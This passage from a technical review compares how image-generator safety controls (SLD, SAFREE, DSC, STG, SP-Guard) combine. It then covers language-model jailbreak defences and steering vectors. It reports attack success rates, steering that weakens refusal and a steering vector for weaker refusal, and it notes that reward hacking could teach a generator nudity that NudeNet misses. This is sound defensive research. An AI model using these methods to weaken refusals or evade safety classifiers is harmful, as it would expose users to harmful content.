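This factor starts at 1, rises to about 1.2 a quarter of the way through, returns to 1 at the halfway point, and then falls to 0. It supports reducing guidance in the second half, but it doesn't support a very large push at the first step.

A strong first step also worsens results on harmless captions. With the highest strength tested and no filter, VESFlow worsened FLUX's FID on these captions from 62.3 to 67.5. Leaving out the first step avoided this. The complete system therefore first checks whether the prompt resembles a list of unsafe words, and applies VESFlow only if it does.

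Kim and colleagues note that the argument for early guidance also assumes the generator makes smaller changes toward the end. Some diffusion language models do the reverse, filling in a few words at first and many later, so a schedule developed for images may not suit them.

### Scheduling two controls together

Almost all of these experiments change the timing of one control. The Ban et al., DNG and CRG papers each study a single form of negative guidance. The SGF tests come closest to scheduling several controls together, because SAFREE was active in all of them, but the steps at which SAFREE acted stayed fixed. To find out which control should act when, researchers would have to vary the timing of both controls and measure every combination on the same prompts.

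An invented example shows why latent guidance could work better either during an embedding edit or after it. Suppose that a generation has 50 steps and that a picture counts as safe once the controls have removed 11 units of harm. The embedding edit acts in steps 1 to 8 and removes one unit per step. Latent guidance acts at constant strength for ten steps, either in steps 1 to 10, overlapping with the edit, or in steps 11 to 20, after it. It removes at most one unit per step.

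| Assumption about the latent guidance | Separate windows | Overlapping windows |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 1 unit per step in steps 1–10 and 0.4 in steps 11–20 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Removes 0.2 units per step in steps 1–10 and 1 in steps 11–20 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| As in the first row, but switches off while the edit is active | 8 + 4 = 12 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

In the first row, early guidance works best, as Kim and colleagues argue. Overlapping windows remove far more harm than separate ones, but also more than necessary. They also apply two corrections to the picture at once in steps 1 to 8, and if these distort it, separate windows are the better choice even here. In the second row, guidance works only once the object has formed, as Ban and colleagues found, and the overlapping schedule removes too little harm. In the third row, the edited prompt hides the signal the guidance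 relies on, so the guidance acts only in steps 9 and 10.

Separate windows succeed in all three cases, but in the first and third they succeed only because late guidance still removes 0.4 units per step. If it removed 0.2, the total would be 10 in both cases and the picture would remain unsafe.

SAFREE with SLD-Medium resembles the separate schedule, and SAFREE with SGF mostly resembles the overlapping one. Comparing these two combinations can't show which schedule is better, because SLD and SGF differ in much more than timing. A cleaner test would combine SAFREE with SGF, applying SGF in steps 1 to 10 in one run and in steps 11 to 20 in another, and then repeat both runs without SAFREE. If moving SGF later worsened results equally with and without SAFREE, the cause would be SGF's own timing. If it worsened them more with SAFREE, the overlap itself would be valuable.

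## Experiments with controllers that choose or jointly set the corrections

A fixed schedule applies the same corrections to every prompt, including prompts where they do damage. A controller measures the state of the generation, then either chooses which correction to apply or computes one that serves several aims at once. CASG, which chooses one harm category at each step, is a simple example. More elaborate controllers also weigh safety against what the user legitimately asked for.

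### Decoupled Safety Control, step by step

*Decoupled Safety Control* addresses a weakness in SLD and SAFREE. Both use a single description of harm to define what the image should not contain, detect it, compute the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. This works poorly when harmful and legitimate content overlap. The paper's controller, DSC, leaves the existing safeguard running, adds its own correction at each denoising step, and handles these four tasks separately.

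DSC first collects evidence from noise predictions that the safeguard has already made. With SAFREE, it computes

$$d^{-} = \epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t, c_f), \qquad d^{+} = \epsilon(z_t, c_f) - \epsilon(z_t)$$

where $c_f$ is the filtered embedding. The vector $d^{-}$ is the part of the prompt's effect that filtering removes, and $d^{+}$ is what the filtered prompt still contributes.

It then scores two ways of intervening, which the paper calls routes: suppressing the harm outright, or balancing suppression against the legitimate content. Each route $r$ has a candidate correction $g_r$ and a preservation direction $h_r$, which is the prompt's effect minus the safeguard's own correction. The main scores are

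$$\pi_r = \tfrac12\big(1+\cos(g_r, d^{-})\big), \qquad \kappa_r = \tfrac12\big(1+\cos(h_r, d^{+})\big), \qquad \eta_r = \max\big(0, \cos(g_r, h_r)\big)$$

Unsafe pressure $\pi_r$ is high when the candidate matches the unsafe part of the prompt. Preservation demand $\kappa_r$ is high when the preservation direction matches the legitimate part. The overlap $\eta_r$ measures how much the candidate would also affect legitimate content. A fourth score, support, is the average of a map $q_r$ that gives each position or token a weight between 0 and 1.

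A route is admissible if its preservation demand is at least 0.80, its overlap is at most 0.56, and its support is at least 0.08. DSC takes the admissible route with the highest unsafe pressure. If neither route is admissible, DSC *releases*, which means it adds nothing and the safeguard takes its ordinary step.

The chosen route determines the update. Let $v$ be the candidate correction multiplied by its support map. Suppression uses $v$ as it is. Balancing first removes some of the part that lies along the preservation direction:

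$$\tilde u = v - \gamma\,\frac{v\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h, \qquad \gamma = \min\left(1, \frac{\eta}{0.56}\right)$$

(The paper labels both cases as suppression, but only this one protects the prompt.) Finally, DSC sets the strength and the fading:

$$u = (1-\rho)\,\alpha\,\tilde u$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales the update to about the length of the safeguard's own correction, within limits of 0.94 and 1.22 for SAFREE. The factor $\rho$ is zero for the first 72% of the steps and then rises steadily to at most 0.85, so the added correction fades but never disappears.

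In an invented example, the latent has two numbers and the preservation direction is $(0, 1)$. The candidate for suppression is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the candidate for balancing is $(0.87, 0.5)$. Both candidates have full support.

| Route | Unsafe pressure | Preservation demand | Overlap | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | No |
| Balance | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |

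Suppression has the higher unsafe pressure, but its overlap exceeds 0.56, so DSC balances. With $\gamma = 0.5/0.56 = 0.89$, DSC removes 89% of the overlapping part, which leaves $(0.87, 0.05)$. If the safeguard's own correction has length 1, $\alpha$ is 1.15 and the update becomes $(1.00, 0.06)$. At step 43 of 50, halfway through the fading, the update would be half as long.

If the overlap had been 0.60 on both routes, DSC would have released. It therefore adds nothing in the most entangled cases, even though removing the overlapping part is meant for those cases.

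The method would be hard to reproduce from the paper, which gives no formula for the candidate corrections and has no accompanying code. The paper also doesn't specify whether the sampler adds or subtracts the update. With SLD, the unsafe evidence is the prediction for the prompt minus the prediction for the list of harms, so it points away from the harms, whereas with SAFREE it points toward them.

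### Large gains on one safeguard at a time

The researchers tested DSC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same nudity prompts and settings as SGF. They tuned its parameters on separate prompts and used the same values for every collection.

| Controls | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD + DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
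| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

DSC does much better than SGF on MMA-Diffusion, where SGF left 29.7% with SLD and 42.3% with SAFREE. The five student raters also judged fewer images unsafe with DSC (15% and 13%) than with SGF (44% and 48%).

SLD and SAFREE differ by 28 points on MMA-Diffusion when used alone, but by only 0.2 points with DSC. This suggests that DSC largely determines the result on these prompts. DSC can't run without a safeguard, so its own rate is unknown and the independence benchmark can't be calculated.

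DSC roughly doubles the correction when its update points the same way as the safeguard's, so the stronger correction could explain some of the gain. It can hardly be the main reason for the gain with SLD, because even SLD-Max let 84% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts through in tests by Yoon and colleagues.

On the seven categories of CoPro, the average Q16 score fell from 17.0 to 13.1 for SLD and from 15.3 to 8.8 for SAFREE, and it fell in every category for both. Human ratings also fell, but by different amounts. For SAFREE, they fell from 13.0% to 10.7%, about a third of the drop in the Q16 score. For SLD, they fell from 18.3% to 11.9%, a larger drop than in the Q16 score.

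The quality measures also give conflicting results. FID improves with both safeguards, and with SAFREE it is better than for the undefended model. But the CLIP score drops by about 0.6 in both cases, which means the images match harmless captions slightly less well. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, adding DSC to SAFREE reduces the Ring-A-Bell rate from 27.8% to 3.8%, with a similar improvement in FID and a smaller drop in the CLIP score.

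DSC adds little computing time because it reuses existing predictions. The time per image rises from 4.94 to 5.10 seconds on an H100, compared with 5.18 for SAFREE with SGF. DSC also stays at full strength for much longer than the windows that worked best for SGF, so prolonged guidance need not ruin the image if the controller can limit the guidance at individual steps.

### Five parts that depend on one another

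To measure what each part of DSC contributes, the researchers replaced one part at a time with SAFREE's default behaviour and reran MMA-Diffusion. The complete controller lowers the attack success rate from 60.1% to 16.7%.

| Part replaced | Attack success rate | Gain lost | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the current state | 39.4% | 22.7 points | 52% |
| The scores | 41.9% | 25.2 points | 58% |
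| Choice of route | 45.2% | 28.5 points | 66% |
| Construction of the update | 46.2% | 29.5 points | 68% |
| Strength and fading | 49.2% | 32.5 points | 75% |

If the parts contributed separately, the losses from removing each one would add up to at most 43.4 points, the total gain. They add up to 138.4, so the parts must depend on one another. For example, if a 40-point gain requires two parts, removing either one loses all 40 points, and the losses add up to 80. A developer therefore can't expect a gain of 28.5 points from adding DSC's routing rule to another control.

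The 32.5-point loss in the last row is the most surprising result. The strength factor stays between 0.94 and 1.22, and the fading affects only the last 28% of the steps, so neither seems able to explain it. SAFREE's edit ends early by default, which may explain the loss. If the replacement also confined DSC's correction to the early steps, the row mainly measures the benefit of correcting for longer.

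Removing parts one at a time also can't identify the smallest version that works. Adding them to SAFREE one by one would help find it, and testing all 32 combinations of the five parts would show which ones depend on each other. The ablation covers only SAFREE and one prompt collection, so the pattern may differ for SLD.

The main limitation of DSC for combining safeguards is that it controls only one at a time. It was tested with SLD and with SAFREE in separate experiments, never with both together. Its routes are different ways of adjusting a single safeguard. A controller for both would need routes such as "SLD only", "SAFREE only", "both" and "neither". It would also need a new score, because DSC compares a correction with the legitimate content but not with another safeguard's correction.

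### One safety score for two stages

SAFREE edits the prompt before any picture exists. A control that later corrects the latent has to work with the result, whether or not the edit helped. STG, the control from *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that did well on retrained models, connects the two stages because it computes its edit from the predicted picture. It obtains this prediction from the current latent:

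$$\hat x_0(z_t, c) = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(z_t, c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the latent's variance that comes from the picture rather than from noise. For nudity, the safety score $g$ is the negative sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for the exposed body parts it detects. STG then adds $\rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat x_0(z_t, c))$ to the embedding.

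A small enough step in this direction can't lower the score of the predicted picture, so the edit and the picture can't work against each other as far as the scorer can tell. STG repeats the update through most of the denoising, but only when the predicted picture scores as sufficiently unsafe. (The text describes updates from step 5 to step 45 of 50, whereas the printed algorithm gives steps 10 to 40 at the same setting.)

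The researchers also used the same score to guide the latent directly, so the two stages can be compared under one objective. On harmless COCO captions, guidance on the latent gave an FID of 26.9 and a CLIP score of 30.0, while guidance on the embedding gave 22.0 and 31.1. With no control, the scores were 23.2 and 32.0. Their explanation is that a changed embedding still passes through the generator, which keeps the result close to pictures it would normally produce, whereas guiding the latent directly lacks this constraint and can exploit errors in the scorer. They didn't test both kinds of guidance together.

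On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, STG was safer than SLD and SAFREE and changed the images less. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including similarity to the original model's images.

| Control | Defense success rate | Similarity | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – | 15.8 |
| SLD | 76% | 0.65 | 22.7 |
| SAFREE | 36% | 0.73 | 23.2 |
| STG, fastest setting | 79% | 0.90 | 23.9 |
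| STG, slowest setting | 92% | 0.84 | 50.8 |

The comparison favours STG because the same classifier, NudeNet, both guides it and scores the results. The researchers repeated the evaluation with another nudity classifier, and STG still did best at similar levels of image preservation. Running the generator at half precision reduces STG's high memory use from 45 to 23 gigabytes with almost no change in safety.

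STG also works on newer generators. On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, it raised the defense success rate from 11% to 70% on FLUX, from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 4% to 77% on SDXL. On a generator that needs only four steps, it raised the rate from 2% to 80%, so a usable safety gradient is available even in very short generations. However, these images changed a great deal, with similarity falling to 0.48.

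### Guidance that adapts to the prompt

*SP-Guard* addresses two weaknesses of SLD: it uses the same settings for mild and extreme prompts, and at high strength it changes the whole image. During the first ten steps, SP-Guard only measures risk. For each unwanted concept $s_j$, it compares the direction in which the prompt shifts the noise prediction with the direction in which the concept would shift it. It averages the cosine over those steps and keeps the highest value:

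$$P = \max_j\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t}\cos\big(\epsilon(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon(z_t),\; \epsilon(z_t,c_{s_j})-\epsilon(z_t)\big)$$

After that, it steers away from the unwanted concepts with the weight

$$\mu = \lambda(t)\cdot\max(0,P)\cdot M$$

The factor $\lambda(t)$ starts at 4 and later drops to 1. The mask $M$ is $1+|\psi|$ for the 10% of numbers in the latent on which the unwanted concepts have the largest effect, and zero elsewhere. Here $\psi$ is the cosine between the prompt's direction and the unsafe direction at each position. When $\psi$ is 0.5, a risky prompt with a $P$ of 0.3 gets an early weight of 1.8, well above SLD's maximum of 1, while a mild prompt with a $P$ of 0.05 gets 0.3.

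The absolute value in the mask seems to be a mistake, because it gives positions where the prompt pushes directly away from the harm as much weight as positions where the prompt pushes toward it.

The researchers tested SP-Guard on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The harmful rates below are averages over four classifiers.

| Control | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
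| None | 25.2% | 78.5% | 67.3% | 27.2% | 19.4 | 31.0 |
| SLD-Strong | 11.6% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 15.5% | 25.8 | 29.6 |
| SLD-Max | 10.0% | 33.8% | 41.9% | 13.4% | 33.9 | 28.8 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 48.6% | 15.1% | 20.8 | 30.4 |

The abstract claims that SP-Guard generates safer images than existing methods, but it is safer than SLD-Max only on Ring-A-Bell. On the other three collections, it is about as safe as SLD-Strong or slightly safer. Its main advantage is that it achieves this level of safety with much less damage to harmless pictures.

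SP-Guard leaves 90% of the latent unchanged, which should also give a second control more room to act. But its risk score could be too low when SP-Guard is combined with SAFREE, which edits the prompt embedding in the first five to nine steps. SP-Guard takes most of its risk measurements in those steps, so it would underestimate the original prompt's risk and guide too weakly for the rest of the generation, after SAFREE had restored the original embedding. This follows from the two schedules, but the paper doesn't test the combination. Measuring risk with the original embedding would avoid the problem but require an extra prediction in each of those steps.

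### Learned weights and planned corrections

DSC and SP-Guard rely on hand-written rules. A developer could instead train a small network to set the strength of guidance, as Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, did for ordinary classifier-free guidance. They left the image generator unchanged. The training adds noise to a real picture up to a level $t$, uses the guided generator to take it back to a lower level $s$, and compares the result with the same picture noised directly to $s$. In its simplest form, the loss is

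$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde x_s(\omega) - x_s\big\|^2$$

where $\omega$ is the guidance weight, $\tilde x_s(\omega)$ the guided result and $x_s$ the directly noised picture. The network learns a weight for each prompt and each pair of noise levels. On ImageNet, these weights varied widely. The class "prairie chicken" received no guidance at all, while "paintbrush" received strong guidance for much of the generation.

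On COCO captions, the learned weights improved FID from 31.2 with a constant weight to 18.0, but lowered the CLIP score from 30.6 to 29.5. When Galashov and colleagues added a reward for a high CLIP score to the training, the CLIP score rose to 30.6, but FID worsened to 28.4. The experiments measure image quality and prompt fidelity, not content safety.

The same training could set two safety strengths if the reward came from a safety classifier. Since the network can output zero, it could also learn to switch off a control that a prompt doesn't need. Galashov and colleagues warn that optimising the reward alone may lead to *reward hacking*, in which the score rises without the intended improvement. With NudeNet as the reward, the network might learn to produce nudity that NudeNet misses.

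All of these methods determine the correction for one step at a time. Liu, Zhang and You (2026), in *AegisFlow*, treat the whole generation as a single control problem. Their method looks for the series of corrections $u(t)$ that minimises

$$J = \int_{t_0}^{t_f}\left[\frac{\lambda_t}{2}\|u(t)\|^2 + \beta_t\,B(x(t),t)\right]dt + \Psi(x(t_f))$$

The first term penalises large corrections. The barrier $B$ grows without limit as the latent $x$ approaches the edge of the permitted region, so a correction that looks good now but leads toward the edge later is heavily penalised. The term $\Psi$ measures how far the final result is from the goal.

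Solving this exactly is impractical. After several simplifications, the correction becomes

$$u \approx -s_t\,\beta_t\,\nabla B - \frac{1}{\lambda_t}\,\nabla\Psi, \qquad s_t = \int_t^{t_f}\frac{d\tau}{\lambda_\tau}$$

With constant $\lambda$ and $\beta$, the weight on the barrier is proportional to the time remaining, so the safety push is strongest at the start and falls to zero at the end. Kim and colleagues recommended the same schedule for SGF for different reasons. The agreement is weak evidence because it depends on treating quantities that change during generation as constant.

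Liu and colleagues tested AegisFlow on face editing, maze navigation and a simulated robot arm, where the constraint was to preserve a person's identity or avoid obstacles. In the maze, its paths kept a safety margin of 0.049, compared with 0.020 for a method that corrects only the current step. They didn't test AegisFlow on harmful content, for which a developer would first have to define the edge of the permitted region. They prove that the path stays inside that region for the exact solution, but state that the proof doesn't cover the approximation the algorithm uses.

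### Projecting one correction against another

Researchers who train one network for several tasks face a similar problem, because a change that helps one task can harm another. PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is a simple remedy. If two gradients $u$ and $v$ point more than 90° apart, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$u' = u - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v, \qquad v' = v - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|^2}\,u$$

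It then uses $u'+v'$. If the angle is 90° or less, it leaves both gradients as they are.

The same arithmetic works for two safety corrections. In the earlier example, the directions away from sexual content, $u = (1, 0)$, and away from hate, $v = (-1.2, 1.6)$, are 127° apart. Their plain sum, $(-0.2, 1.6)$, pushes slightly toward sexual content. Projection turns them into $u' = (0.64, 0.48)$ and $v' = (0, 1.6)$, which add up to $(0.64, 2.08)$. The push away from sexual content rises from −0.2 to 0.64, while the push away from hate falls only from 1.4 to 1.28.

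However, if the two corrections have equal lengths, projection makes their sum longer, by 60% at this angle, without changing its direction. A developer could get the same result by turning up both controls, and the longer sum might overshoot.

Projection also doesn't determine which correction is right. In the earlier example, where control A removes 1.0 units of harm and control B adds back 0.3, PCGrad raises the net removal from 0.7 to 0.91, which is still less than A removes alone. Projecting only B would restore the full 1.0, but this requires knowing that A is the one to trust. DSC's balancing route is also a one-sided projection. It changes only the safety correction, to protect the prompt's legitimate content, whereas PCGrad would change both corrections to protect each from the other.

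None of the papers on DSC, STG, SP-Guard, learned weights or AegisFlow applies PCGrad to two safety controls, so its effect on a stack's harmful rate is still an open question. A first test could record the angle between SLD's correction and the shift from an embedding edit at every step. If the angle rarely exceeded 90°, PCGrad would rarely change either one.

### Setting two strengths together

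Developers usually choose the strength of each control in a stack for using that control alone, but the best strength may be different when another control is active. The table gives invented rates of harmful output for every combination of three strengths.

| | B off | B at strength 1 | B at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| A at strength 1 | 35% | 18% | 20% |
| A at strength 2 | 25% | 17% | 28% |

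Someone who tunes the controls separately will choose strength 2 for both and get 28%, which is destructive interference because A alone reaches 25%. At strength 1, the two controls are complementary and reach 18%. Whether controls interfere therefore depends on their strengths, and a pair that looks incompatible may only be set too high.

None of the five papers reports such a joint search for two safety controls. The STG researchers kept their control at the same strength when they added it to several versions of DUO, although the more weakly retrained versions left it far more to correct. Kim and colleagues used different strengths of Safe Denoiser with SAFREE and with SLD, so they adjusted one control to suit the other but didn't vary both.

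At five seconds an image, testing nine combinations on 1,000 prompts would take only about 12.5 hours on one processor. The first row and column provide the rates for each control alone at a higher strength, which are necessary for a fair comparison with the stack. A developer would also have to measure image quality in every cell, then test the winning combination on new prompts, because the lowest of nine measured rates is probably low partly by luck.

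## Evidence from language models

Language models can also run several safety controls at once, at stages that roughly match those of an image generator. A *system prompt*, the developer's instructions that precede the user's request, changes the model's input, much as an embedding edit does. The model passes each token through a series of layers, and a control can add a correction to the *activations*, the numbers passed between layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and a control can change these probabilities before the model picks a token. An output filter can check the finished text. The match is only rough because a denoising step revises the whole picture, whereas a language model adds one token at a time and keeps it. A language model can also write a refusal, so most of the studies measure refusals.

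### Combining defences against harmful requests

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 28 defences, alone and combined, on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers questions about pictures. To see how each defence works, they asked the model whether it would refuse a request and read off the probability $p$ that it would. They then computed the mean shift

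$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{with defence}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{without}}\big]$$

separately for harmful and harmless requests, and measured how far apart the two groups' probabilities lay.

They found two mechanisms. A *safety shift* makes the model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless. *Harmfulness discrimination* widens the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 40% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time. A safety shift might raise these rates to 70% and 40%, while better discrimination might change them to 60% and 5%. Fine-tuning and safety reminders in the system prompt mostly caused a safety shift. Rewriting the request by first having the model describe the picture or state the user's intention mostly improved discrimination.

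The paper's names for combinations are misleading. An "inter-mechanism" ensemble combines defences that use the *same* mechanism, such as two reminders, and an "intra-mechanism" ensemble combines defences that use *different* ones, such as a reminder and a rewritten request.

The model's predictions of whether it would refuse a request are only a rough guide to its actual refusals, with a rank correlation of 0.59 across defences. Long and colleagues therefore also had the model answer requests from two collections: MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful words appear only inside the picture, and MOSSBench, which contains openly harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. The table gives results for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. With no defence, it refused 6% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench and 14% in MOSSBench, and answered 98% and 97% of the harmless ones, respectively.

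| Defences A + B | Collection | Refused, A alone | Refused, B alone | Refused, both | Independence benchmark | Harmless requests answered, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder + worked examples | MM-SafetyBench | 12% | 15% | 18% | 20% | 95% |
| | MOSSBench | 32% | 37% | 40% | 50% | 94% |
| Picture description + intention | MM-SafetyBench | 9% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 97% |
| | MOSSBench | 21% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 98% |
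| Intention + reminder | MM-SafetyBench | 7% | 12% | 36% | 13% | 97% |
| | MOSSBench | 20% | 32% | 51% | 37% | 86% |
| Worked examples + fine-tuning | MM-SafetyBench | 15% | 20% | 60% | 28% | 90% |
| | MOSSBench | 37% | 50% | 65% | 63% | 77% |
| Intention + fine-tuning | MM-SafetyBench | 7% | 20% | 28% | 21% | 97% |
| | MOSSBench | 20% | 50% | 43% | 53% | 78% |

The benchmark is the independence formula applied to the requests that the model did not refuse. The top three pairs act only at inference. The other two include fine-tuning on 2,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones, so they more closely resemble guidance on a retrained image model.

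Two defences of the same type add little to each other. Combining a stated intention with a reminder works much better, and this pair beats its benchmark on both collections. A likely reason on MM-SafetyBench is that stating the intention makes the model put the hidden harmful content into words, which supplies the signal that the reminder needs. Alternatively, each defence alone may raise the probability of refusal but not enough to make the model refuse, as with images that stay just above NudeNet's threshold. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

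Fine-tuning with worked examples blocks more harmful requests than any other method in the table, but the model refuses almost a quarter of the harmless requests on MOSSBench. Fine-tuning with the intention step does worse on MOSSBench than fine-tuning alone, which refuses 50% of the harmful requests and answers 88% of the harmless ones. With 196 harmful requests, the seven-point loss could be due to chance.

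The most consistent interference, which Long and colleagues don't comment on, comes from a reminder they call Policy. It lists nine kinds of forbidden content and what is allowed in each area. By itself, Policy raises the refusal rate for harmful requests by two to four points on both collections and both model sizes. But when the system prompt already contains the other reminder, the worked examples or both, adding Policy lowers the refusal rate in nine of twelve comparisons, by up to five points, and leaves it unchanged in the other three. Many of these comparisons share runs, so they are not independent. The list of allowed content may encourage the model to answer, or the long text may weaken the effect of the other instructions.

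The same combination can also behave very differently on another model. In one case, the model described the picture, then answered from the description alone with a reminder in place. The smaller model refused 96% of MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests this way but answered only 25% of the harmless ones. The larger model, with 13 billion parameters, refused 60% of the harmful requests and answered 80% of the harmless ones.

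Long and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", so they counted an evasive but harmless answer as a failure of the defence and a useless answer to a harmless request as a success. They also found the same two mechanisms and similar effects of combining defences in a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B, although they measured only the probability of refusal for that model.

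### Steering vectors and the refusal direction

A *steering vector* is a direction that a developer adds to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The usual method takes $N$ questions, each with an answer $y_+$ that shows the trait and an answer $y_-$ that shows its opposite, and averages the difference in the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(q,\,y_+,\,y_-)}\big[h(q,y_+)-h(q,y_-)\big]$$

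During generation, the control replaces $h$ with $h + m\,v$, where the multiplier $m$ sets the strength. A negative $m$ weakens the trait.

Researchers calculate the *refusal direction* $r$ in a similar way, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding it makes a model refuse more. In an image generator, nobody can directly identify the direction that reduces harm fastest. In a language model, the refusal direction is an imperfect substitute for it, so researchers can measure whether another correction works with or against the model's safety training.

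In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness that are not explicitly about refusing. They tested the models on harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection, both as written and with two simple attacks that add instructions to the request. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

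For each vector, they computed how quickly the attack success rate changes with the multiplier:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5)-\text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

They then fitted a straight line for each model:

$$\text{slope} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1\cos(v, r)$$

A negative $\gamma_1$ means that vectors pointing more toward refusal make attacks less successful. These are the results for the attack with the clearest effect:

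| Model | $\gamma_1$ | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5 | 2% |
| Llama 2, 7B | −36.5 | 87% |
| Gemma, 7B | −82.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | −125.2 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | −180.7 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | −193.4 | 88% |

On the 14-billion-parameter model, two vectors with cosines of −0.1 and 0.1 would have slopes that differ by about 36 points per unit of $m$. The cosine therefore predicts very well whether steering will weaken or strengthen refusal, except in the smallest model, where it predicts nothing.

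But each line is fitted to only a few vectors. For the smallest model, the reported correlation and p-value imply about nine. The vectors also fall into two groups, one pointing toward refusal and one away from it, so much of the fit may reflect the difference between the groups. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. The Qwen results agree, but sensitivity also differs by a factor of more than three among the three models with 7 billion parameters. Longer steering vectors in the larger models could produce the same trend, because vector length affects the slope but not the cosine.

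In the Qwen models, steering with a vector that pointed toward refusal also made false refusals of harmless requests much more common, and a vector that pointed away from refusal made them rarer. A developer therefore can't judge such a vector by the attack success rate alone.

To test whether the overlap causes the change in safety, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering:

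$$v_{\perp} = v - (v\cdot r)\,r$$

where $r$ has length 1. If this overlap were the whole cause, steering should no longer have affected safety. Instead, the average change in the attack success rate, whether up or down, shrank by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. A cosine can thus be a good warning sign even when the direction it refers to explains only a small part of the effect.

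### Removing a learned direction instead

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a paper from August, looked for a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, learns a unit vector $b$ and replaces the steering vector with $v - (v\cdot b)\,b$. It chooses $b$ to solve

$$\min_b\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}}\le\varepsilon,\qquad L_{\text{false refusal}}\le 0$$

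The safety loss falls as the steered model gives more probability to words that typically begin a refusal of a harmful request. The effect constraint keeps the model's output on prompts about the trait close to its output with the original steering vector. The last constraint is meant to keep the model from refusing harmless requests more often than it does without steering. During training, the weight on a constraint rises when the solution violates it and falls when it is satisfied.

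Li and Kasneci tested three models with steering vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success rates averaged over these traits and seven kinds of test, three of which used attacks that were not part of CAST's training.

| | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
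| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

CAST undid almost all of the damage on Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. At every multiplier and for every kind of attack, the attack success rate was at most 4.6 percentage points above the unsteered model's rate. Steering still produced the intended change in behaviour, which was 105% as large as with the original vector on the smaller Qwen model, 113% on Llama and 88% on the larger Qwen model. On borderline harmless prompts, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate.

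Attack success rates below the unsteered model's are harder to explain as the removal of a harmful component. On the smaller Qwen model, CAST lowers the success of several attacks at both positive and negative multipliers. If the vector's effect were linear, reversing the multiplier's sign would reverse the effect. Some of the reduction may therefore come from disrupting the attacks. The safety loss also rewards refusing more often than the unsteered model does.

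Li and Kasneci call the safety cost "separable" from the useful effect, but in their tests the separation depended on the constraints. For corrigibility on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points, while dropping both constraints raised them by 50 points and destroyed the intended effect. Removing more directions didn't clearly help. On the smaller Qwen model, removing two directions instead of one lowered the attack success rate by another 1.9 points but cut the steering effect by more than half.

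The useful idea for a stack is to adjust one control so that it stops damaging another, which in these experiments is the model's own safety training. A developer could try the same optimisation on an image control, replacing the refusal losses with the stack's harmful rate and prompt fidelity.

### Several steering vectors at once

As with corrections in an image generator, a second steering vector weakens the first if the two point partly in opposite directions. Even perpendicular vectors can interfere in later layers, because those layers are not linear.

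*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combined steering vectors for output language, brevity and weaker refusal in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each vector was added at the layer where it had worked best alone. Pairs usually kept both effects, and combining all three worked in some cases. The vectors were close to perpendicular, and combinations became less reliable as the cosine similarity between them rose, as it did for language and brevity at later layers.

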